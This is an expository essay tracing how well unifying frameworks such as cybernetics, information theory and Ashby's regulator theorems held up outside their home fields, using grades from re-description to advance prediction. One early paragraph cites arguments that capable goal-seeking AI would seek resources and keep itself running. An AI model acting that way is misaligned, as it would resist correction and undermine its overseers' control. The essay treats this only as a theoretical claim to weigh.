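# The track record of grand unifying frameworks, from cybernetics to the free-energy principle

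## What a unifying framework claims, and how its record can be scored

A unifying framework is a body of theory that claims the same principles govern systems as different as cells, machines, markets and societies. Researchers have proposed such frameworks since the 1940s, usually in the hope that knowledge of one kind of system would help with all the others. The computer scientist John Holland expressed this hope in a lecture that Horgan (1995) reported in the *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity*. Holland called economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks complex adaptive systems (CAS), and spoke of an intuition that "there are general principles that govern all CAS behavior". He expected those principles to help with trade balances, AIDS and computer viruses.

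Such systems almost certainly have something in common, since any two things do. Holland also claims that what they share governs how they behave. This amounts to claiming a universal law, one that holds for every system in a very broad class, whatever it is made of. Supporting such a law takes evidence from more than one field, and advocates of the various frameworks have differed a good deal in how much they gathered.

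A review of the field, *Universal Complexity Science and Theory of Everything* (2024), treats general systems theory, cybernetics and the later theories of complexity as one continuing search. The movements had different founders and different mathematics, though, and it is worth keeping nine of them apart. In rough order of appearance:

- Cybernetics (1943). Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that one "uniform behavioristic analysis" covers both machines and living organisms. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, gave the field its name.
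- Information theory (1948). Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave communications engineers a measure of information, which others soon applied to brains, genes and languages.
- General systems theory (1950). The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy held that certain principles apply to all systems, irrespective of their parts.
- Catastrophe theory (1972). The mathematician René Thom offered a short list of geometric forms for sudden change of every kind, from the growth of embryos to the shifts of language.
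- Dissipative structures and maximum entropy production (late 1960s and 1970s). The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied order that a steady flow of energy sustains. A related hypothesis holds that many such systems settle where they generate entropy fastest.
- Complex adaptive systems (1984). The founders of the Santa Fe Institute set out to find what Holland would later describe.
- Self-organized criticality (1987) and scale-free networks (1999). Physicists proposed common origins for the statistics of avalanches, earthquakes and market crashes, and for the uneven pattern of links in networks.
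- Scaling laws (1997). Physicists and biologists derived an animal's metabolic rate from its mass, and from 2007 researchers looked for similar rules in the size of cities.
- The free-energy principle (2006). The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that brains, and later all things that persist, act as if to minimize variational free energy, a computable upper bound on how improbable an observation is under a model.

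Some well-known arguments that advanced AI is dangerous have the same form. They claim that almost any capable goal-seeking system, however it is built, would seek resources and try to keep itself running. The results of testing earlier claims of this form are therefore evidence about how much to rely on a general theory of optimization or agency.

### Four grades

Four grades are enough to score what a framework has achieved outside its original field: re-description, shared equation, shared mechanism and advance prediction. An example from Von Bertalanffy's *General System Theory* (1968) can illustrate all four. Suppose a constant percentage of the items in a collection multiplies or decays per unit of time. If Q is the amount and a the constant rate, then dQ/dt = aQ, and the solution is Q = Q₀eᵃᵗ, where Q₀ is the starting amount. The law fits bacteria in a fresh flask, pounds in a bank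 account and, when a is negative, radium atoms. The time to double (or to halve) is about 0.69 divided by the size of a. It can be twenty minutes for bacteria, and it is about fourteen years for a deposit at 5 percent and about 1,600 years for radium.

Re-description restates known facts in the framework's vocabulary without adding any claim that could turn out false. For example, calling a bank account an organism that feeds on interest doesn't change next year's balance, and no bank statement could show the description to be wrong.

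A shared equation is the same mathematical form fitting data from two fields, whatever produces it in each. Anyone who has worked out the doubling time of bacteria can reuse the formula for savings. The same equation also describes the decay of radium, but the three processes have different causes. Bacteria multiply because cells divide, a deposit grows because a contract obliges the bank to pay in proportion to the balance, and radium dwindles because each nucleus has a fixed chance of decaying in any given year. A food shortage slows the bacteria's growth and an antibiotic stops it, but neither affects the savings or the radium. The equation by itself therefore doesn't justify inferences from one system to another. It describes each system only while the rate stays constant, and each field has its own reasons why the rate might change.

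For a shared mechanism, the same kind of cause must produce the pattern in two fields, and someone must have checked that cause independently in each. The population in the flask and a population of rabbits newly landed on an island both grow because individuals reproduce, which a biologist can confirm by counting births and deaths without looking at the growth curve. This shared cause gives some support to inferences from one population to the other. In the flask, food per head falls as numbers rise, so the growth equation needs a second term and becomes dQ/dt = aQ − bQ². The curve then flattens into an S shape that levels off at a/b. Rabbits also eat, so there is reason to expect the same pattern on the island, although predators or disease may disrupt it.

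Finally, an advance prediction is a specific, falsifiable claim about a new field, made before anyone has seen the data. For example, a microbiologist might write down, before the rabbits land, that their population will level off near 4,000. A count of 20,000 would refute the prediction. Fitting the same curve to the census afterwards is a much smaller achievement, because an S-shaped curve can fit many rising series closely if a and b can be chosen freely.

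Each grade applies to a particular claim, so one framework can earn several grades at once, and its failed predictions belong in its record too. The grades don't always come in order. An equation sometimes predicts correctly while the cause remains unknown, though then nobody can say when it will stop working.

Von Bertalanffy drew a similar ladder with three rungs. Superficial analogies, such as the likeness between a growing organism and a growing crystal, were "scientifically worthless". Homologies, where the causes differ but the laws have the same form, made useful models. Explanation, the third rung, meant stating the specific laws of a specific case. He placed general systems theory itself on the middle rung, which corresponds to a shared equation, and no rung corresponds to an advance prediction.

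### Power laws

Many later frameworks relied on a different shared equation, the power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. That power is called the exponent. For example, a valley might have 10,000 landslides of size 1 in a century, 100 of size 10 and one of size 100. The number of landslides is 10,000 divided by the square of the size, so the exponent is −2 (many authors drop the minus sign). Each tenfold increase in size divides the number of landslides by 100, whatever the starting size.

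Taking the base-ten logarithm of each figure turns the sizes 1, 10 and 100 into 0, 1 and 2, and the counts into 4, 2 and 0. The three points then lie on a straight line with a slope of −2. Any power law gives a straight line on these axes, while an exponential gives a curve. The power law's line is straight because taking logarithms of N = Cxᵏ gives log N = log C + k log x, so log N changes linearly with log x, with the exponent k as the slope.

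Quantities that follow a power law have no typical size. Newman contrasts them with human height in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. A histogram of city sizes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

A nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot is weaker evidence of a power law than it looks. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 (in the convention without the minus sign) and fitted a line to the logarithmic histogram. The fit gave 2.26, with an apparent error of only 0.02, while a formula applied directly to the numbers gave 2.500. Data that follow no power law at all can also look straight over a limited range. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007)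 calls straightness a necessary but by no means sufficient condition.

Even a genuine power law does not identify its cause. The physicist James Crutchfield told Horgan, "You need not only statistics but also mechanisms." Newman reports as conventional wisdom that many different mechanisms produce power laws. Horgan made the same point with the bell curve, which describes both intelligence scores and the apparent luminosity of galaxies, though few scientists would look for a common cause.

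### Universality classes

In the physics of phase transitions, a shared exponent does justify inferences from one system to another, and several later frameworks drew on its prestige. A universality class is a set of materials that share the same exponents near a phase transition despite different microscopic details. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives the standard example. A liquid is denser than its vapor, but as the fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference shrinks to zero as a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. This means the difference roughly halves when the fluid gets eight times closer to the critical temperature. The exponent is the same for xenon, which reaches its critical point at 17 °C, and neon, which reaches it at −229 °C. It is also the same for the magnetization of certain magnets as they warm towards the temperature where magnetism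 vanishes, and for the ordering of atoms in two-metal alloys.

Physicists can explain why using the renormalization group. They begin with a crude model, often the Ising model, a lattice of arrows that point up or down and interact with one another. They average out all detail below a certain length, rescale what is left, and repeat the step indefinitely. Very different models converge on the same end point, whose mathematical properties fix the exponents. For systems whose parts interact only over short distances, the end point depends essentially only on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components in the quantity that measures order. The fluid, the magnet and the alloy all have three dimensions and one component.

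*Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* describes the crude model's predictions for real fluids near the critical point as exact, although nothing in a fluid resembles an arrow on a lattice. The inference from model to fluid is safe because the theory identifies the two features that matter, and an experimenter can establish both for a new material before measuring any exponent. It holds only near the transition, because farther away other details of the material also affect its behavior. Even near the transition, fluids show small corrections that magnets lack.

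Matching exponents alone would not have been enough. Gravity and electrostatic attraction both weaken with the square of distance, but Rodriguez notes that Kenneth Wilson, a founder of the method, distinguished this "trivial" universality from that of critical points. The technical sense of "universality" dates from the early 1970s. Physicists have since extended it by analogy to phenomena such as percolation and protein folding, but according to Rodriguez only where they could identify a property that stays the same across scales and apply the same mathematics. A match between earthquakes and stock prices would need equivalent support before anyone could use one to draw conclusions about the other.

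### False, untestable and proved

An advance prediction has to be able to fail. The philosopher Karl Popper considered a theory scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. The model case in Popper (1957), in *Science*, is Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implies that starlight passing near the sun bends by a calculable amount. Astronomers photographed the stars during the eclipse of 1919 and found the predicted shift in their apparent positions. The theory would have been refuted if the shift had been definitely absent.

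Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Freud and Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, and an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper argued that because no behavior could contradict either theory, the many cases that seemed to confirm them were not evidence for them.

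An untestable theory differs from a false one, which made a testable prediction that failed. Popper thought Marx's theory of history was first false and then untestable. Its early versions made predictions that failed, and its followers then reinterpreted the theory and the evidence until nothing could count against it. Some attempts to save a theory are legitimate, however. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* explains that this attempt differed because it made a new prediction, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper did not regard untestable ideas as meaningless, and he allowed that some become testable later.

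A mathematical truth needs no test, which is different from being false or untestable in Popper's sense. We can prove that dQ/dt = aQ has the solution Q₀eᵃᵗ, and no observation of bacteria could overturn the proof. But to find out whether the bacteria in a particular flask grow according to the equation, we have to count them. Einstein drew this distinction in his 1921 lecture *Geometry and Experience*, where he said that the propositions of mathematics are certain only insofar as they do not refer to reality.

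It can be hard to tell a framework's mathematics from its claims about the world, because both often go by the same name. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) uses the principle of least action as an example. This principle derives a system's motion by minimizing a quantity, the action, computed over its whole path. The derivation is mathematical, but the claim that real physical systems move this way is empirical. If most of them did not, the mathematics would still be valid, but only a curiosity. Noether's theorem only links symmetries to conservation laws, and the paper finds the free-energy principle closer to that theorem than to least action. The principle's defenders largely agree. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) grants that the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, and says that the specific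 model a researcher adopts for a specific system is what can be falsified. Until a researcher commits to such a model for an actual cell or brain, the mathematics can at most re-describe what biologists already know about it.

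## Cybernetics: purpose as negative feedback

Cybernetics grew out of wartime research on anti-aircraft guns, which must aim where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces its main ideas to the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on this problem. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth came to think that a guided weapon and an animal can be purposeful in the same sense. They described that sense in a seven-page 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*.

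### Purpose seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered an object only through its inputs and outputs. They defined an input as any outside event that modifies the object, an output as any change the object produces in its surroundings, and behavior as any change of the object with respect to those surroundings. They knew that organisms and machines are mostly different inside. Organisms consist largely of big protein molecules, and machines are made largely of metal. A television receiver builds its picture one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, while the eye has about 120 million rods and cones working in parallel.

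"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behavior in steps. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy for its own output. A soaring bird's behavior is passive, because the bird only steers energy that remains in the air. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. Purposeful behavior is called feedback behavior, or teleological behavior, if signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but gets no such correction, because it is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

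Feedback behavior can also be predictive. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. The paper suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

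They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a goal. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it has no goal in this sense because its hands do not move toward any final position.

The definition's weak point is that it depends on an observer's interpretation. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but gives no rule for telling a right interpretation from a wrong one. The paper concedes that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but defends the concept as useful. It treats purpose as a physiological fact, at least in voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects the purpose, and the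 right muscles contract without any further decision.

### The dispute with Richard Taylor

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor took these definitions literally and pointed out that even a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. The definition of a goal was just as loose, because the paper never explained "correlation", and in ordinary usage two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relationship. Nahas reports that, by Taylor's reasoning, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on January 1 becomes purposeful, because it has reached a final condition correlated with an event. Taylor also concluded that a roulette wheel, one of the paper's own examples of a purposeless machine, becomes purposeful when someone adds a weight to it.

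The feedback account of purpose also had trouble with goals that do not exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had described the problem in 1918, using the example of someone hunting for a pin. The hunter is not responding to any particular pin and can keep hunting in a room that contains none. This differs from a torpedo steering by signals from a ship, because a missing pin sends no signals.

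Replying to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without speculation about the structure of the acting object. They gave way on the roulette wheel by broadening the category of purposeful behavior to include a weighted wheel and a compass needle, as passive cases. They also complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything, if not everything, in their earlier paper.

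In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the rebuke that he had attacked their conception of purpose without offering his own, and offered one based on belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. He still saw no way to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in people's purposes. He added that their thesis was not new, since Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. Perry had doubted that such devices were purposeful, because he thought that acting for the sake of an end requires an animal that tries different means and learns which work.

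Taylor had the stronger argument about purpose in general. If a compass needle is purposeful, it is hard to think of anything that comes to rest and is not, and calling the needle purposeful only restates that it comes to rest. But his examples are much weaker against the narrower idea of behavior controlled by its own error, meaning the difference between the present state and the goal. Pushing the hands of the broken clock forward shows that it lacks this kind of control, because the hands stay where they are. A compass needle does swing back, so the experimenter also has to find a signal that carries the error and check that blocking the signal stops the correction. This requires looking inside the object, which the 1943 method excluded.

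### Feedback that overshoots

Negative feedback is control in which a system uses the gap between its present state and a goal state to reduce that gap. Suppose the error starts at 1 and the controller corrects k times the error at each step. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − k), so after n steps it is (1 − k)ⁿ, which shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, the errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and continue toward zero. With k = 1.5, the controller overshoots each time, but the error still shrinks, giving 1, −0.5, 0.25. With k = 2.5, every overshoot is larger than the error before it, giving 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375.

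Delay makes this worse. If the controller responds to the error as it was one step ago, the new error is the present error minus k times the previous one, and the upper limit for k falls from 2 to 1. With k = 1.5, which was stable without the delay, an error that has stood at 1 for two steps now goes to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.63, and the swings keep growing. The error may have changed sign by the time a correction arrives, and the correction then makes it larger. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this effect when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies. Their example was a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots it, receives a stronger signal from the other side and overshoots again by more.

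Wiener and Bigelow knew this fault from machinery. As Nahas recounts, they asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor and often found it after injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The three conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

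Neuroscientists still regard the cerebellum as essential for coordinating voluntary movement, and neurologists still look for this tremor when they suspect damage to it. But the account of how it works has changed. Signals from the eyes and limbs arrive too late to steer a fast movement, so on a widely held view, the cerebellum learns to predict the results of motor commands, and corrections can begin before the error is sensed. It also seems to contribute to language and other abilities that don't involve movement. The conjecture identified the right organ and was roughly correct about its function, but feedback is only part of the explanation.

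This is the closest cybernetics came in 1943 to an advance prediction. Wiener and Bigelow inferred from the behavior of machines that a certain human disorder should exist, and they could have been wrong. But physicians had long since described the tremor and connected it with the cerebellum, so the prediction was new only to Wiener and Bigelow.

The same equation for the error can describe a gun turret or an arm. In some cases there is also good evidence for a shared mechanism. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe how a center in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when the temperature of its blood falls. A physiologist can trace the sensor, the signal and the response in the animal without knowing anything about heating systems, and each has a counterpart in a thermostat. In the preface to the second edition of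 *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the role of feedback had become well established in both engineering and biology.

The same cow also shows the limits of the idea. If a stream of ice-cold air blows past it, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin sense the cold and the body responds before any error has occurred. Conant and Ashby called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", and the cow uses it mostly as a backup. This is hard to reconcile with the 1943 paper's statement that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback.

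### Two laws for every regulator

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who also built machines, looked for laws that would hold for any regulator. He described the subject of cybernetics as "all possible machines", whether or not anyone had made them (quoted in David Auerbach's 2017 review *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*).

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, limits how far a regulator with a given number of responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes. Suppose the wind can leave a ship pointing in any of eight compass directions, and the helmsman can only leave it alone or turn it half a circle. If he turns it whenever it points south, southwest, west or northwest, it always ends up pointing north, northeast, east or southeast. The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.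 Each heading can then arise in at most two ways, one for each response, so the helmsman cannot reduce the eight directions to fewer than 8/2 = 4. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

The proof is simple and correct, but its assumption often fails. A ship tied to a quay at both ends points the same way in all eight winds, so one response is enough to keep the outcome the same. Anyone who applies the law to a company or a government also has to count the disturbances, and the count depends on how finely they distinguish them, such as whether they treat strikes at two factories as one kind of disturbance or two.

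Conant and Ashby wanted their theorem to show that a regulator has to be a model of what it regulates. Engineers had treated modeling as one useful method among several. In the theorem's set-up, the system takes various states with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Regulation is best when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which is Shannon's measure of how spread out they are.

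In any given state, all the responses that the best regulator makes must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, shifting a little probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator would not be the best. The regulator can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest, which makes the simplest of the best regulators a rule that assigns a single response to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be an efficient regulator for survival.

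The theorem does not support its title. Conant and Ashby admitted in the text that some optimal regulators are not models, and dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit the mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth with pointing out the discrepancy in blog posts. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. He objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, which a brain would have to infer from its senses, and that a regulator counts as a model even if it only copies the state as its response. By the same definition, a regulator that always makes the same response is a model. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a thermostat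 that reliably heated a bedroom to 350 °F would meet it.

Wentworth proved a version in which the regulator really must store a model, but it needs stronger conditions. Information has to arrive in two parts. There has to be a penalty for storing the first part, and the second has to determine which of many different tasks the regulator faces. Because the facts that will matter aren't known in advance, a regulator that performs as well as possible while storing as little as possible has to keep exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the information received so far.

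Virgo and colleagues started from a different problem, which was that researchers in artificial life had built many simple agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. Their new theorem covers these agents by changing what it means to have a model. An agent counts as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside.

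A thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C. It switches the heating on at 19 and off at 21, and the room warms by a degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by a degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat and room then cycle through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change correctly with new readings. If the heating is on and the next reading is 21, the thermostat switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" allows for 21. Virgo and colleagues proved that, for every good regulator in a deterministic system with discrete time steps, an observer can attribute to the regulator beliefs that fit the evidence and imply that its goal is being met.

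The theorem has no exceptions because it requires so little that even a doorstop satisfies it. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief about the world never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what its goal is, so the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues don't conclude that a designer must begin by building a model. They think their result could lend theoretical support to efforts such as that of Richens and colleagues (2025) to extract world models from AI agents trained on many tasks.

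Conant and Ashby hoped that a proof would predict mechanisms that experimenters could look for in the brain. Neither their theorem nor its successor can do this alone, because a regulator with one fixed response can satisfy both. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to specify which model a particular brain holds and what the animal would do differently without it. Until then, saying that the brain models its world in this sense only redescribes what the brain does.

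### Society and the decline of the field

Social scientists were among the keenest members of the early cybernetics meetings, but Wiener tried to dampen their hopes. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that some friends who wanted to extend the methods of the natural sciences to anthropology, sociology and economics showed "an excessive optimism, and a misunderstanding of the nature of all scientific achievement". He argued that precise science had succeeded where observers hardly disturb what they observe, whereas a study of the stock market is likely to upset the market. Social statistics also come in short runs, because conditions change before enough data have accumulated.

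The main American series of meetings ended in 1953, and cybernetics was fading by the end of the 1960s. According to the historian Ronald Kline, whose book Auerbach was reviewing, it suffered from being too many things at once, among them a field of study, a worldview, a theory of automation and a fad. Its leading figures died, younger researchers had less sympathy for it, and artificial intelligence took its place within computer science. Auerbach contrasts cybernetics with information theory, which lasted because it remained a technical framework with its own equations.

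Cybernetics' claim to be universal may have made the field hard to hold together. *How to Be Universal* (Bowker, 1993) studies how cyberneticians argued for that claim between 1943 and 1970. Sociologists of science call a group or method an "obligatory passage point" when everyone working on a problem has to go through it. Bowker describes cybernetics as a "distributed passage point" instead. If that means cybernetics could enter any discipline at many places, it also gave researchers little reason to stay in the field once they had borrowed what they needed.

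The statistician Cosma Shalizi drafted a blunter explanation in the 1990s, in the notebook page *Cybernetics*. Shalizi argued that cybernetics, as a general study of abstract machines, turns into the existing mathematics of dynamics or computation. As a science of communication and control, it has the problem that animals, machines and societies communicate and control in quite different ways. The features they share are mostly very general, such as the need for feedback and for a channel to carry information. If so, a shared mechanism like the one in the cow and the thermostat has to be established case by case, and calling a society a feedback system only redescribes it until someone finds the sensor and the signal.

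Shalizi did credit cybernetics with about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of applied mathematics, and with helping to start cognitive science. He wrote that a book on how neurons encode information would once have passed for a masterwork of biological cybernetics but now counted simply as good neuroscience. In 2021 he called his old verdict "a little harsh". He had assumed that people were already using ideas like the need for an effective feedback channel wherever they would help, which now seemed too optimistic to him.

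## Information theory outside communications engineering

Information theory began with a narrower subject than cybernetics. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how fast a cable or radio link could carry messages, and how much noise would reduce that speed. He set meaning aside at the start of his 1948 paper because the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The equipment has to work for every message someone might send, so the engineer needs to know only how likely each one is.

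### Entropy and channel capacity

The entropy of a source measures how uncertain the receiver is about the next message. The name comes from thermodynamics, which has a formula of the same form. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. Each side of a fair coin has probability 1/2, and log₂(1/2) is −1, so a toss has an entropy of ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A choice among four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the answer. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since a receiver who always guesses heads is usually right.

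Entropy is also the shortest average length that a code can have. If the four options have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Writing them as 0, 10, 110 and 111 gives an average message length of 1.75 digits, and no unambiguous code has a shorter average.

The information that gets through a noisy channel is the entropy of the received signal minus the part that noise contributes. The channel's capacity is the highest rate that any choice of input can achieve. For example, if a line flips one binary digit in ten at random, noise accounts for 0.47 bits of each digit received and the capacity is 0.53 bits per digit. Shannon proved that suitable codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, but not at rates above it.

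The proof depends on conditions that communications engineers can often meet. They can measure how often each signal occurs and how often noise corrupts it. They can also collect messages into long blocks and encode each block as a whole, as the best codes require.

### The bandwagon

Psychologists took up the theory quickly. *Information Processing* describes a database search that found no psychology articles mentioning information theory from before 1950, and 153 from 1950 to 1956. In *Information Measurement*, the psychologist George Miller described colleagues who used words like "redundancy" and "channel capacity" in surprising contexts, as if they had "a new slant on some of the oldest problems in experimental psychology". Biologists, linguists and social scientists also borrowed the theory. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory,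 asked in an editorial whether the group should follow them into these fields.

Shannon replied in 1956 with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon". Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes him as writing that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He expected some of its concepts to prove useful there. But Shannon argued that the core of the theory was a branch of mathematics, and that if a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, that is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact". Each field would have to frame and test its own hypotheses.

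Shannon was not the only one to object. According to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*, the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued strongly against applying the theory indiscriminately in psychology, though some of his objections may have rested on a misunderstanding of it. John Pierce, an engineer who had worked with Shannon, wrote in 1961 that much of what he had read on information theory and psychology was "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas", in a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016). Some of the borrowing did more than rename old ideas and produced claims that experiments could contradict.

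### Reaction time and movement

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hick wrote this as T = b log₂(N + 1), where N is the number of lamps and the 1 is added because the person must also decide whether any lamp has lit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. The formula gives 0.4 seconds for three lamps and 0.6 for seven.

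A logarithmic relationship between reaction time and the number of lamps doesn't show that entropy is the right measure, because the number of lamps predicts the times equally well. In 1953, Ray Hyman separated the two by making some lamps light more often than others, which lowers the entropy without changing the number of lamps. Average reaction time followed the entropy. This was a success for the theory, although people reacted to the rare lamps faster than their information content predicted.

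Later experiments narrowed the law's range. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that several researchers found the law holds only for unpractised subjects, and that after enough training the number of choices makes no difference to reaction time. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press whichever key vibrated under their fingers, and they were about as fast with eight keys as with two. Eight equally likely keys carry 3 bits and two carry 1, so the number of bits doesn't determine reaction time in every task. The law also did not hold in a model of group choice in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, where the time to pick the best of several options rose exponentially with their number.

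The psychologist Donald Laming objected to the analogy because Shannon's efficient codes need long runs of messages to encode in blocks, while a person in Hick's experiment responds to one lamp at a time. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* defends a modified version of Hick's idea that needs no such codes. In its simulations, neurons signal through their firing rates, and the time to transmit a message grows in proportion to its information. The simulations show that this mechanism could work, but not that people's brains use it. So far, Hick's law shares an equation with information theory, and it has known exceptions.

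Paul Fitts applied information theory to human movement in 1954. He proposed that the time to reach a target of width W at distance D is T = a + b log₂(2D/W), where a and b are constants fitted to data. He called the logarithm the index of difficulty, treating distance as the signal and width as the noise. For a target 16 cm away and 2 cm wide, 2D/W is 16 and the difficulty is 4 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance raises the difficulty to 5 bits, so the law predicts that either change slows the hand equally. Fitts's practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in four tasks.

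Fitts's law also follows from negative feedback, without assuming a channel. Edward Crossman and Peter Goodeve suggested in 1963 that the hand makes a series of corrections, each removing a fixed share of the remaining distance. If the share is one half, a hand that starts 16 cm from the center of the target is 8, 4, 2 and then 1 cm away. It reaches the edge of a 2 cm target after four corrections and the edge of a 1 cm target after five. The number of corrections is log₂(2D/W), where D is the starting distance and W is the target's width. Recordings of real movements usually show only one or two corrections, so this isn't the full mechanism either. But because feedback can produce the same equation, the fit of Fitts's law is no evidence that the arm is a communication channel.

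Fitts's law was useful anyway. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes how Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell built such laws into a set of rules for predicting how people perform simple computer tasks. A designer who has measured the constants a and b for a pointing device can predict how long it will take to hit a button of a new size before anyone builds the screen. Researchers still use the measure to compare devices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that users in a one-dimensional pointing task managed 4.9 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.4 with a brain-computer interface. These predictions and measurements cover new equipment, but they concern the same human arm and wouldn't justify a prediction about any other kind of system.

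### Memory in chunks

Miller's 1956 paper "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two" compared two human limits. Bits seemed to be the right unit for one of them, the limit on identifying a single stimulus, such as a tone by its pitch or a dot by its position on a line. People make few errors with a handful of alternatives, but adding more hardly increases the information they transmit. According to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, the ceiling averaged around 2.5 bits across many such studies, which is enough to distinguish about six alternatives.

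In immediate memory, by contrast, the number of items people could repeat was much closer to constant than the number of bits. They could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 1 bit each, or about five words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people who could repeat five of these words should also have been able to repeat about 50 binary digits.

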